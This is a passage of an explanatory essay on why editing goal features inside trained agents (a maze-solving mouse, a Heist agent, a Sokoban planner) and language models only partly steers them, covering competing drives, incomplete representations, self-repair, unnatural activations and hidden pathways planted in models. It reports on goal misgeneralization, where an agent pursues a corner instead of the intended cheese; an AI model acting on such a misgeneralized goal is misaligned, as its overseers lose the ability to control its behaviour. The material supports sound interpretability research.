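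Measuring a competing drive without the edit gives better evidence for it. When the maze has no cheese, the unedited mouse is most likely to follow paths near the route to the top right, so something other than cheese draws it that way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more direct measure, scoring agents on both the cheese goal and the corner goal in a similar maze task where the top-left corner is the misleading location. An experimenter could use such a score to measure the pull of the corner in each maze before making any edits.

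Changing the rival's strength would be more informative still. When channel 121, the signal to go up, was set to zero in the 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse began finding the cheese in 15.7 percent of them and stopped finding it in 3.5 percent. Researchers could silence the same channel while using channel 55 to send the mouse to the bottom right. If the pull of the corner was causing the edit to fail, the edit should now succeed more often. But it would also succeed more often if channel 121 had been giving the wrong direction to the cheese, so success would not settle whether the rival was a drive or a mistake.

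Researchers can also vary the strength of the competing drive through training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a procedure that moves the cheese to a random square with probability α and otherwise puts it in the corner. Training with a higher α would reinforce a drive towards the corner less. If such a drive is what limits steering, edits should work better in agents trained with a higher α, and in every agent an edit should draw the agent to a square about as often as real cheese there would.

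## Reading two: only part of the goal representation was found

An edit to an agent's goal feature can partly fail if the network represents the goal's location in several places and researchers edit only some of them. The later layers then receive two conflicting locations. The agent may go to the new goal in situations where those layers depend mostly on the edited activations, and to the old goal where they depend mostly on the others.

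This could make even an agent with a single drive only partly steerable. The maze agent is a good candidate. Eleven channels in one layer track the cheese, so editing channel 55 leaves ten that still mark its true position. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly, as one would expect if the other ten largely made up for it. Contradictory channels didn't seem to confuse the mouse, though Mini and colleagues pointed out that they could have. If the network had used the cheese to locate the top-right corner, marking the cheese on the left in one channel and on the right in another might have seriously damaged the mouse's ability to navigate.

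### Editing more channels

If the unedited channels limit the edit's effect, editing more of them should help. When Mini and colleagues edited all eleven channels instead of channel 55 alone, the average score in 13×13 mazes rose only from 0.647 to 0.695.

The score is a normalized path probability, so 0.695 is the probability per step, not the share of attempts in which the mouse reached its target. At that rate, the mouse would walk a 20-step path without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts.

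The eleven-channel edit did better despite a smaller dose in each channel, +1.0 instead of +5.5. The team concluded that editing more of the network's circuits works better than editing one more strongly. But the eleven doses add up to 11, twice the single-channel dose. If the later layers added the channels together, setting channel 55 to +11 might have worked as well. The team had tuned both doses to redirect the mouse as strongly as possible, which suggests that a larger single dose would not have helped. However, they chose the +5.5 by hand on one maze, so a larger dose might have worked better in other mazes.

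The team also removed the cheese for these measurements to reduce the variance. This makes them a mild test, because without cheese the unedited channels can't draw the mouse to an old location and only fail to support the new one. If those channels do hold the mouse back, editing channel 55 alone should score lower when there is real cheese elsewhere in the maze, and editing all eleven channels should have a larger advantage.

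It is also unclear how much of the possible effect either edit achieved, because Mini and colleagues show the floor and ceiling for this experiment only as heat maps, without averages. If the floor were 0.50 and the ceiling 0.75, the eleven-channel edit's result of 0.695 would be a recovered share of 78 percent. With a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90, the share would be only 32 percent.

### Moving the real cheese

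The heat maps show that real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. To measure this, the team left the network unedited, put the cheese on each square in turn and computed the same score. They reasoned that if the eleven channels were the only ones the network used to track cheese, editing them would probably attract the mouse as strongly as real cheese on the same square. It didn't, so they inferred that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

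The corner is there whether the cheese is real or simulated by edits, so a fixed pull towards it can't explain why the edits work less well than real cheese. An expectation that cheese is usually near the corner can't explain it either, because that should weaken the effects of real and simulated cheese alike. Real cheese might weaken the corner's pull by some route that bypasses the eleven channels, but that route would itself be an undiscovered part of how the network responds to cheese.

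The next step of the inference is less secure because the edits only crudely imitated cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of positive values in channel 55, whereas the edit set a single activation. The eleven-channel edit also used the same value in every channel, and there is no particular reason to think real cheese produces equal values. The later layers learned to respond to natural patterns, so they might respond less to an artificial one even if the eleven channels contained all the network's information about the cheese's location.

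Researchers could separate these explanations by running the network twice on the same maze with the mouse on the same square, once without cheese and once with cheese at the target, and copying the eleven channels' activations from the second run into the first. If the mouse then responded as it does to real cheese, the handmade values would explain the gap. If it still responded less, the network would be using information outside those channels. Mini and colleagues did copy natural activations in their resampling experiments, but from mazes with different walls, and they measured changes in the mouse's actions, not path probability. Their results therefore can't be compared with the scores for real cheese.

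The proposed test is unusually informative because the network has no memory and everything its later layers compute from the picture passes through the layer the team edited. Copying all 128 channels of that layer would therefore reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly. If copying eleven fell short, the missing information would have to be in the other 117, and in a limited part of each, because convolutional layers pass information only a short distance at a time.

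When the team resampled eleven of those 117 channels at random, the donor's cheese location made almost no difference to the mouse's behaviour, which suggests that any missing information is not spread evenly over the channels. But a random sample of eleven could easily miss a few important channels. If five of the 117 tracked the cheese, the sample would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time.

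### Goal information elsewhere in the network

In many networks, a later layer can get the original goal by a path that bypasses the component researchers edit. In an agent with memory, the original goal may also persist from an earlier step. The Sokoban agent has memory, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in it that represent planned paths.

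Editing late in the network creates a different problem, because the network may have already converted the goal's location into many separate signals about what to do. The maze agent's last convolutional layer has many of the direction channels that *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* described. Editing one of them would leave the others indicating the original direction.

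*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures how much of a language model's representation a few components can leave out. The researchers asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the answer, and set them to the values they take for a matching statement with the opposite answer. This removed between 53 and 57 percent of the models' preference for the correct answer. On average the models still favoured the correct answer, even though the most important neurons the researchers had found were set to values for the opposite one.

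### Components that compensate for damage

Part of the remaining preference may come from components whose effect grows when others are disabled. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect. A researcher who disables the known parts of a goal representation may find that the agent behaves much as before because other parts compensate.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, play a large part in writing the right name to the output. The model's margin is its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing the three heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

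The estimate that the three main heads account for about 11 percent of the behaviour is too low, because eight backup heads compensated for their removal by roughly tripling their own contribution to the margin, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

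The backups are also hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can have the same activations as an irrelevant component, and removing either one alone changes nothing. The difference appears only after the main components are disabled. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate before and after disabling the known components, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

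Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. They suggest that the compensating components oppose the main ones all the time, and that removing the main component releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the signal in their chosen neurons step by step from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, but the contributions of most of the components they tested changed roughly linearly with the signal. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test changed this way, and all seven were heads that normally oppose the main ones. Gong and colleagues' own backups were not completely dormant either, since they contributed before any removal and responded more as more of the main heads were removed.

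A counterweight opposes a real goal signal as well as an edited one. If an edit reproduces natural activations, counterweights should weaken it no more than they weaken the real signal, so they can't explain why real cheese works better than the edit. A backup can explain this if it takes the old goal's location from the unedited activations. In the maze agent, such a backup would have to be in a later layer, because the edited layer's channels have already been computed when the edit is made.

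Similarly, a need for large steering doses doesn't by itself show that researchers have missed part of a representation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, and the reversal grew with the size of the addition. This happens even in ordinary, unedited runs, and they suggest that it helps explain why steering language models takes such extreme doses.

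The amount of self-repair also differs between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on the Mary-and-John task, removing enough heads from each to lower the margin by 0.5. A 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while a 12-billion-parameter model was still about 0.38 short. These results come from a different type of network than the maze agent, and nobody has shown that the maze agent repairs itself, so self-repair is only a possible reason for the agent's failures.

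### Features that miss some cases

A feature can also be incomplete because it represents the goal in only some situations. This is a known problem with sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to decompose a network's activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope each feature will represent one recognizable concept.

The pressure to use few features can leave gaps in a general feature. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Since "snake" always starts with S, the dictionary can use one fewer feature by encoding the S in the "snake" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then works for most S-words but unexpectedly fails for "snake". *A is for Absorption* (2024) named this problem "feature absorption" and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.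 *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that researchers can score absorption as the share of a concept's cases that its main feature misses and other features cover.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for a feature to miss cases. Some dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input, so a feature that would otherwise be active stays off whenever enough others score higher.

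An absorbed goal feature would make an edit fail in some kinds of environments. For example, a dictionary might have a general feature for "the goal is on the left" and a special one for "the goal is in a dead end on the left". Switching off the general feature would stop the agent from going left in most mazes but do nothing in those where the goal is in a dead end, because the feature was already off there. A stronger edit to the general feature wouldn't help, but editing the special one would.

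Dictionaries can contain overlapping features as well as gaps. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) studied networks that solve mazes written out as text. It first looked for the features for a connection between two squares by comparing mazes with and without that connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because many features were active for the same connection.

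### Adding features and stopping the search

If missing features cause the failures, adding them to the edit should bring its success rate closer to the ceiling, mainly in the environments where the smaller edit failed. Adding the same number of random features should do little. If competing drives caused all the failures, the edit would already be at the ceiling, and adding more features would not improve it.

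The size of each improvement depends on how the network combines its copies of the goal. If the later layers add them up, editing each copy should contribute something. If any one copy is enough to attract the agent, the first edit should achieve most of the effect and further edits should add little. Such copies are easy to miss when researchers damage them one at a time, because the others are still intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that restoring components one at a time in a damaged run reveals them. Channel 55 roughly fits this pattern, since setting it to zero did little while setting a positive value often redirected the mouse. The small gain from editing all eleven channels also fits.

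Reaching the ceiling is therefore not enough to end the search. If one copy can attract the mouse in a maze without cheese, an edit to that copy might match real cheese while several others remain undiscovered. To check for other copies, researchers can move the real cheese while holding the known channels at their values from before the move. If the mouse still responds to the new location, the network must be getting it from somewhere else. The search can stop when, in mazes not used to choose the channels, the edit matches real cheese at each location and the mouse no longer responds to moved cheese while those channels are held fixed.

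Finding nothing new in a repeated search is weaker evidence that the whole representation has been found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the parts of four language models that distinguish living things from objects. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers ran the same search again and found almost nothing. They acknowledged that a backup circuit could still exist, either spread over many connections or detectable only with different data or a different measure of success.

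A better score doesn't guarantee that the added components are the right ones. Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness, roughly how differently a circuit and the full model respond when the same components are removed. Adding eight heads chosen by their method reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but disabling those heads resembled disabling the known backups much less closely than disabling the eight heads did.

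In the maze agent, adding channels must eventually reproduce the effect of real cheese, because copying all 128 does. That would show only that the cheese's location is somewhere in the layer, so the number of channels needed matters as much as the final score. The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found by eye would be most of the network's representation of the cheese if fifteen were enough, but a much smaller part if it took a hundred.

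## Reading three: the edit puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself

An edit can fail even if the agent has a single drive and researchers have found its whole goal representation, because the edit may produce activations that real observations never cause. Training adjusted the network's weights to produce good actions from the activations that observations do cause, but did not constrain how the later layers respond to any others. The edited agent might therefore go where the researchers intended, carry on as before, or do something that no goal explains.

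If the edit puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, a success rate of 70 percent may reflect the edit more than the agent. Even when the agent turns left as intended, the disturbance may have pushed it that way without making the network represent a goal there.

This explanation is most convincing for very large doses. When Turner added twenty times the top-right vector, the maze agent mostly tried to go down or left. A competing drive or an unedited channel might make the agent ignore a stronger corner signal, but neither readily explains why it would go the opposite way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this kind of breakdown in a mathematical model of steering, which assumes that larger doses push activations farther from their usual region, on average, and that a language model's abilities decline as this happens. These assumptions don't establish the dose at which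 the damage starts, and most goal edits use moderate doses.

### Combining two natural states

Activations can be unnatural even if every number is ordinary, as Grant and colleagues show with a layer of only two activations. Each state of this layer is a point on a plane. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, and measure positions from its centre. One natural state is at the right-hand edge, at (r, 0), and another is at the top, at (0, r). An edit that takes the first activation from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

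√(r² + r²) = √2 × r ≈ 1.41r

The network produces both of these numbers on real inputs, but never together.

If the network's natural states were spread evenly over a disc, only about one in ten random mixtures of their activations would land outside it. If the states all lay on the rim, almost every mixture would miss the rim. The risk of producing an unnatural state therefore depends on how tightly the activations constrain one another. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex region safe from this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Such independence is unlikely in a layer where many channels respond to the same maze.

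So resampling can still put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, even though every value it uses comes from a real input. When Mini and colleagues copied eleven channels from another maze, the other 117 still encoded the walls of the original maze.

Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of edit in language models. One adds the average difference in activations between two situations. Another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third uses distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that resampling along them changes the output as the researchers predict. They compared edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from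 natural ones than comparable sets of natural activations were from each other.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call any such departure from natural activations "divergence", and consider it harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 100 to one and subtracting 100 from the other may make both very unnatural, but the layer's output stays the same. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights W, any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if a layer responds only to whether an activation is positive or negative, an unnatural size doesn't affect its output.

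Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. The network distinguishes class A from class B using three units that each output zero unless their input is high enough, and it answers A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to the activations for B.

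| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, unedited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A, unedited | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds on both B inputs. On the first, it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, which is also active for a natural A. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that the edit had worked through different units.

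Grant and colleagues suggest guarding against this by moving the edited activations to the nearest point among the natural A states and their mixtures. Unit 3 then outputs zero and the first success disappears, which they take as confirmation that this success depended on divergence. But in this example the second success would disappear too, because both edited inputs move to the same point, halfway between the two natural A states, where all three units output zero. So an effect can disappear under this test even if it used a unit that is active on natural inputs.

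Hidden pathways can also make an edit's success depend on the environment. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, and an additional number that depends on the context. Without an edit, the network answers C only if this number reaches 1. After the edit to the first B, it answers A while the number is below 0.75, and C above that. Researchers who tested only low numbers would see the edit succeed every time. Those who tested the whole range would see partial success, and might look for a competing drive that doesn't exist.

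### Training edits to stay natural

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to edits found by training, such as those from distributed alignment search. Normally, the training rewards only the intended change in output. They add a penalty for the distance between the edited activations and a natural target, which is the average of activations from real inputs that already have the properties the edit is meant to create. The training then minimizes

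total loss = behaviour loss + ε × distance from the natural target

where ε sets how much naturalness counts. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε made the edited activations more natural without lowering the success rate.

They also trained edits with the penalty alone, on a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes. The earth mover's distance was 0.007 for these edits, compared with 0.032 for edits trained on behaviour alone, and both kinds succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. When they trained an edit on some of the classes and tested it on the others, the more natural edits transferred better, and divergence during training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in transfer. An edit that works perfectly where researchers develop it may therefore fail elsewhere because it is unnatural, which could explain partial steerability.

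The penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart. They also warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The transfer result comes only from artificial data. The method also needs real inputs with the intended properties. In a maze, experimenters can create these by putting cheese at the target, but such inputs may be hard to find for a language model's goals.

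### Keys in a maze

Experiments with a reinforcement learning agent that plays Heist show several of these problems. Heist is a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained a network with five convolutional layers to play it, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm held one of the three keys or the gem, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

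The student then added the same number to every activation in the fourth layer. At +4.8, the agent took the green key first 94 percent of the time. For the red key, the best result in this layer was 52 percent, at −5.8.

The edit may have worked so well for green because it roughly resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. Strongly negative activations in this layer mark places the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding 4.8 everywhere also raises the activations, but across the whole maze, while collecting the blue key raises them around that key. Lowering the activations doesn't resemble any later stage, and the student was unsure why it led the agent to the red key.

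The student suggested that red was difficult because the agent always collected that key last in training and so had learned not to go to it first, which would be a competing drive. But adding 0.3 to every activation in the second layer made the agent take the red key first 75 percent of the time. The learned order was the same in both experiments, so it can't by itself explain why one edit reached 75 percent and the other only 52.

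The results for the gem differed even more. The agent could be steered to it at most 3 percent of the time through the fourth layer, 12 percent through the second and 50 percent through the first. A researcher who edited only the fourth layer might conclude that almost nothing in the network could direct this agent to the gem first. (An edit to the first layer could also work by changing which object the network detects, in which case 50 percent would not measure control over the goal either.)

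The student also tried to redirect the agent by setting one channel to a chosen value at one location. Most of the settings that worked were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of that channel's normal values. The later layers can therefore respond to such values, but the channel hardly ever reaches them in play.

Setting whole regions of the layer to zero was a more natural edit, because zero is within the normal range. The student did this in three arms of the cross, and in every test the agent went to the fourth. The agent avoided the edited arms whatever objects the student moved into them. This supports the idea that the activations mark places worth visiting. It doesn't show that they represent the green key, even though the agent would go to that key every time if the student left only that key's arm unedited.

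Even in these edits, the activations were natural only when taken individually. During a game, the activations around a key approach zero after the agent collects it. In the experiment, they were zero while the key was still in the image, a combination that may never occur in normal play.

### Poor edits to good features

The difference between 52 and 75 percent for the red key suggests that a poor edit can make an agent seem less steerable than it is. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem more directly by making two different edits to the same representation.

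Wurgaft and colleagues asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In the model's activations, the seven possible answers form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The usual way to steer from Monday to Thursday is to move the activations in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, where natural activations are rare. They compared this with moving the activations along the loop.

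Moving around the loop made Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday the most probable answer. Along straight lines, the answer jumped between days that were not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more probable than any day. Across this task and three similar ones, answers along straight lines were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural answers as those around the loop. Both routes began and ended at the same natural states, so the difference came entirely from the states in between.

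The same pattern appeared in a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Halfway along a straight line between the activations for two positions, the network drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. Along the curve of natural activations, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Someone who tested only the straight line might conclude that the network's representation of position had been only partly identified, when the problem was the path the edit took. This network predicts images and doesn't choose actions, but an agent that represents its goal's location along a similar curve would presumably have the same problem.

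### Successes by another route

An unnatural edit can also succeed without touching the feature that normally controls behaviour. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen in language models, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) later used their construction to explain why a successful edit can mislead. The construction requires one component that varies without affecting behaviour and another that never varies but would affect behaviour if it did.

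Suppose an activation x is +1 when an agent's goal is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses x. Another activation, y, is always 0 on natural inputs, although the agent would turn right if y were positive. Neither is the agent's real goal feature. If we resample along the diagonal direction, which is made up equally of x and y, the edit can still steer the agent. The goal is on the left in the original run, so its state (x, y) is (−1, 0), and on the right in the donor run, so its state is (1, 0). The difference between them is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the original state gives (0, 1), which makes y positive, so the agent turns right.

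A donor with its goal on the left would change nothing, because its state is the same as the original, so the edit would pass the usual check for resampling. It would also redirect the agent, and its success rate could be very high even though the agent never uses y to represent anything.

This is a particular danger when researchers search for the edit that works best. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured it by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the experiment, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. After an edit succeeded, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

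In one task, models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search to find edits that would change the answer. With the three types of planted pathway that drove individual neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits worked mostly through the planted pathways. On a grammar task, where the natural signal was strong, the share was at most 7 percent in the smallest model but higher in the larger ones. So a search will often use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's normal mechanism. Researchers dispute how often networks develop such shortcuts by themselves, and experiments with planted pathways can't show this.

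Trying several doses by hand and keeping the most effective one is also a search, though a much weaker one. The same is true of a search over layers, so the 75 percent for Heist's red key could partly reflect a shortcut and not only a better edit to the same goal.

### How far from natural?

Researchers can check for divergence by measuring how much an edit changes the activations and comparing that with how much they vary naturally. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this while studying how a language model arrives at statements such as "almost certain" about its own answers. They raised or lowered the stated confidence by adding a direction to the activations at the line break after the answer. They then calculated two numbers from the original activations h and the edited activations h′:

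cosine similarity = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

norm ratio = ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖

The cosine similarity is 1 if the edit leaves the direction of the activations unchanged, and falls as the angle between h and h′ grows. The norm ratio is the length of h′ divided by the length of h. Both are needed, because multiplying every activation by 15 leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but raises the norm ratio to 15.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated the natural range by comparing unedited activations from pairs of different questions, using 3,000 questions. The table shows the range covering the middle 90 percent of pairs, along with the results for edits at two doses.

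| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Edits at dose 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Edits at dose 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

A cosine similarity of 0.992 is close to 1 but below the natural range. It corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, while 0.998 corresponds to less than 4 degrees. Kumaran and colleagues describe all their edits as well within natural variation, which is true at dose 2 but not at dose 5. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the larger dose, because smaller doses also changed the stated confidence.

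The same edits made one token after the line break changed the activations by about as much, but the stated confidence did not change. This makes it unlikely that the effect at the line break was just general disruption. The effect could still have come from a hidden pathway that only the activations at the line break can reach.

Setting one of the maze agent's 32,768 activations to +5.5 would barely change either number for the layer as a whole. If the activations were typically about 1 in size, the cosine similarity would still be around 0.9995, even if +5.5 were far outside that channel's normal range. The comparison with each channel's 99.9th percentile in Heist suits such edits better.

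*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automates the check. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from their average in units of their natural spread. By default, it flags any distance above 2. A fixed threshold is questionable because the distances of natural states grow with the number of activations. For 100 activations with bell-shaped distributions, a typical natural state has a distance of about 10.

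The library then classifies a flagged edit as pernicious if it changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference between the answers, and as harmless otherwise. For goal edits, this rule would count nearly every flagged success as pernicious, because a successful edit is meant to have a large effect, and a large effect doesn't show which pathway produced it.

Liu and Chen used their planted pathways to test whether distance can identify the misleading successes. They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a misleading success as less natural than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the "he" or "she" task, two common measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were, perhaps because a small push could change the answer through a planted pathway, while a large one was needed through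 the normal mechanism.

A test of the later layers did better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models for pathways where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. The disc example shows the same difficulty, since each coordinate of the point (r, r) is within its natural range.

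### When an unnatural edit is still evidence

Divergence alone doesn't invalidate a result, and Grant and colleagues say so about the three methods they measured. Some divergence is unavoidable in this kind of experiment. To find out what one channel does, researchers have to move the cheese signal in that channel alone, so it will no longer match the picture or the other channels. They may even want an unnatural edit, for example to confirm that a certain direction doesn't affect the later layers.

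Whether the network ever reaches the edited state by itself doesn't matter if the researchers claim only that adding 4.8 sends the Heist agent to the green key, but it matters a great deal if they claim that the agent normally chooses its target through the overall level of these activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* draws the same distinction between controlling a model and explaining what it computes when nobody intervenes.

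Some evidence also suggests that hidden pathways are not a common cause of success. Liu and Chen applied their test of the later layers to the same four language models without planted pathways, and at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. But when they barred distributed alignment search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, about 30 percent of the successes it still found on the grammar task in one model appeared to rely on such neurons. The test would also have missed most unnatural combinations, since it caught at most 2.6 percent of the misleading successes when pathways of that kind were planted.

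If an edit is equally unnatural in every maze but works only in some, its unnaturalness alone can't explain the difference. The later layers might respond to the edit differently depending on the walls, as the small network's response depended on its context. But that is a specific claim about the network, and it needs its own evidence, as would a claim about a competing drive or a missing channel.

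## A Sokoban agent whose measured steerability ranges from 4.6 to 99.7 percent

Researchers have edited features inside a single trained network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and reported success rates from 4.6 to 99.7 percent. They kept the network's weights the same and changed only which features they edited, how they edited them, which levels they used and what they counted as a success. Any one rate is therefore a poor measure of how steerable the agent is, but the differences between rates help explain why edits fail.

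### Plans instead of goals

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. The agent walks up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. It solves the level by getting every box onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if that corner isn't a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network, a DRC (deep repeating ConvLSTM), for two billion steps. A DRC is a convolutional network with memory. This one has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move, starting each time with the activations from the previous pass. An edit can therefore persist into later steps, but so can the old plan in any activations the experimenters didn't edit.

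The features in these experiments represent the agent's planned moves, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a certain square. They relate to the agent's goal only indirectly. If an edit replaces a good plan with a bad one and the agent returns to the good one, the edit has failed, but the agent has behaved as expected for one that still wants the boxes on the targets.

In most cases, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent dropped the inferior plan they had given it, worked out a better one and followed that. In one nearly empty level, their edits controlled the agent's first four steps, but it switched to a shorter route on the fifth, which they did not edit. That run counts as four successes if we score each step and as one failure if we score the whole route.

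### Four probes on hard levels

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits based on four probes. They used a set of hard levels that a well-trained network of the same type had failed to solve. For a probe with coefficients p, they changed the activations h at the relevant square to

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here p·h is the probe's reading and α is the level the edit has to reach. If the reading is already higher, the edit does nothing. The team tried a range of values for α and kept the best one for each probe.

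| What the probe predicts | Average over the alternatives | At least one alternative works |
|---|---|---|
| The target the agent will fill next | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| The box it will move next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The direction in which it will walk | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The direction in which it will push a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |

Of these features, the next target is the closest to a goal, and editing it worked least often. However, its probe was the least accurate, with an F1 score of 54, compared with 86 for box directions. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 100. The edit may have failed because the probe had not found the right direction in activation space, so the 4.6 percent is weak evidence about whether the agent uses such a feature.

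The rules of the game can explain part of the gap between the two columns. To push a box left, the agent has to stand to the right of the box, and the square to the left of the box has to be empty. A box with a wall on its left therefore can't be pushed left or right. If the agent is about to push that box up, at most one of the three alternatives, pushing it down, is possible. Even a perfect edit would then score no more than 33 percent on the average count, though it could score 100 percent on the other. Unless researchers leave out impossible moves, the highest possible average count is well below 100 percent.

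One of the two other reasons the team gave for the failures was that the agent seemed to resist getting boxes stuck. For instance, it avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to come away from the wall to reach a target.

The agent doesn't need a second goal to behave this way, even though the behavior resembles a competing drive. The goal of getting the boxes onto the targets is enough to make it reject a push that would make this impossible. A simple habit of keeping boxes away from walls would also block harmless pushes, such as those towards a target beside the wall. If the agent blocks only harmful pushes, its refusals are arguably better evidence about its goal than the successful edits are.

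So far this rests mostly on the team's impression of which edits worked. A stricter test would compare the success rates of attempted pushes that leave the level solvable and those that don't. The team already had a search program that found optimal solutions to Sokoban levels, and a similar program could check whether a level is still solvable after each push.

The other reason was that each edit changed only one square. Suppose the agent plans to push a box three squares to the right. If an edit changes the plan on the first square to "down", the activations for the next two squares still represent pushes to the right. This is a version of the second reading, except that the missing parts are other squares rather than other features.

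### Channels in place of probes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, returned to the same network and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. (Taufeeque and colleagues published a later version of this work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.) They found 20 channels that represent the boxes' future movements, 10 that represent the agent's, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another eight represent the agent's next action, and eight mostly mark the targets. They could not label the remaining 21.

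They also worked out how the path channels interact, which explains how the old plan on unedited squares can undo an edit. Some of the network's weights extend a plan from each square to its neighbours, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A neighbouring square that still holds the old plan can therefore restore it on the edited square. Other weights make the channels for different directions suppress one another, so that the strongest direction on a square remains active and the others fade. In one level with two equally good routes, a slight initial advantage was enough for one route to eliminate the other within two steps.

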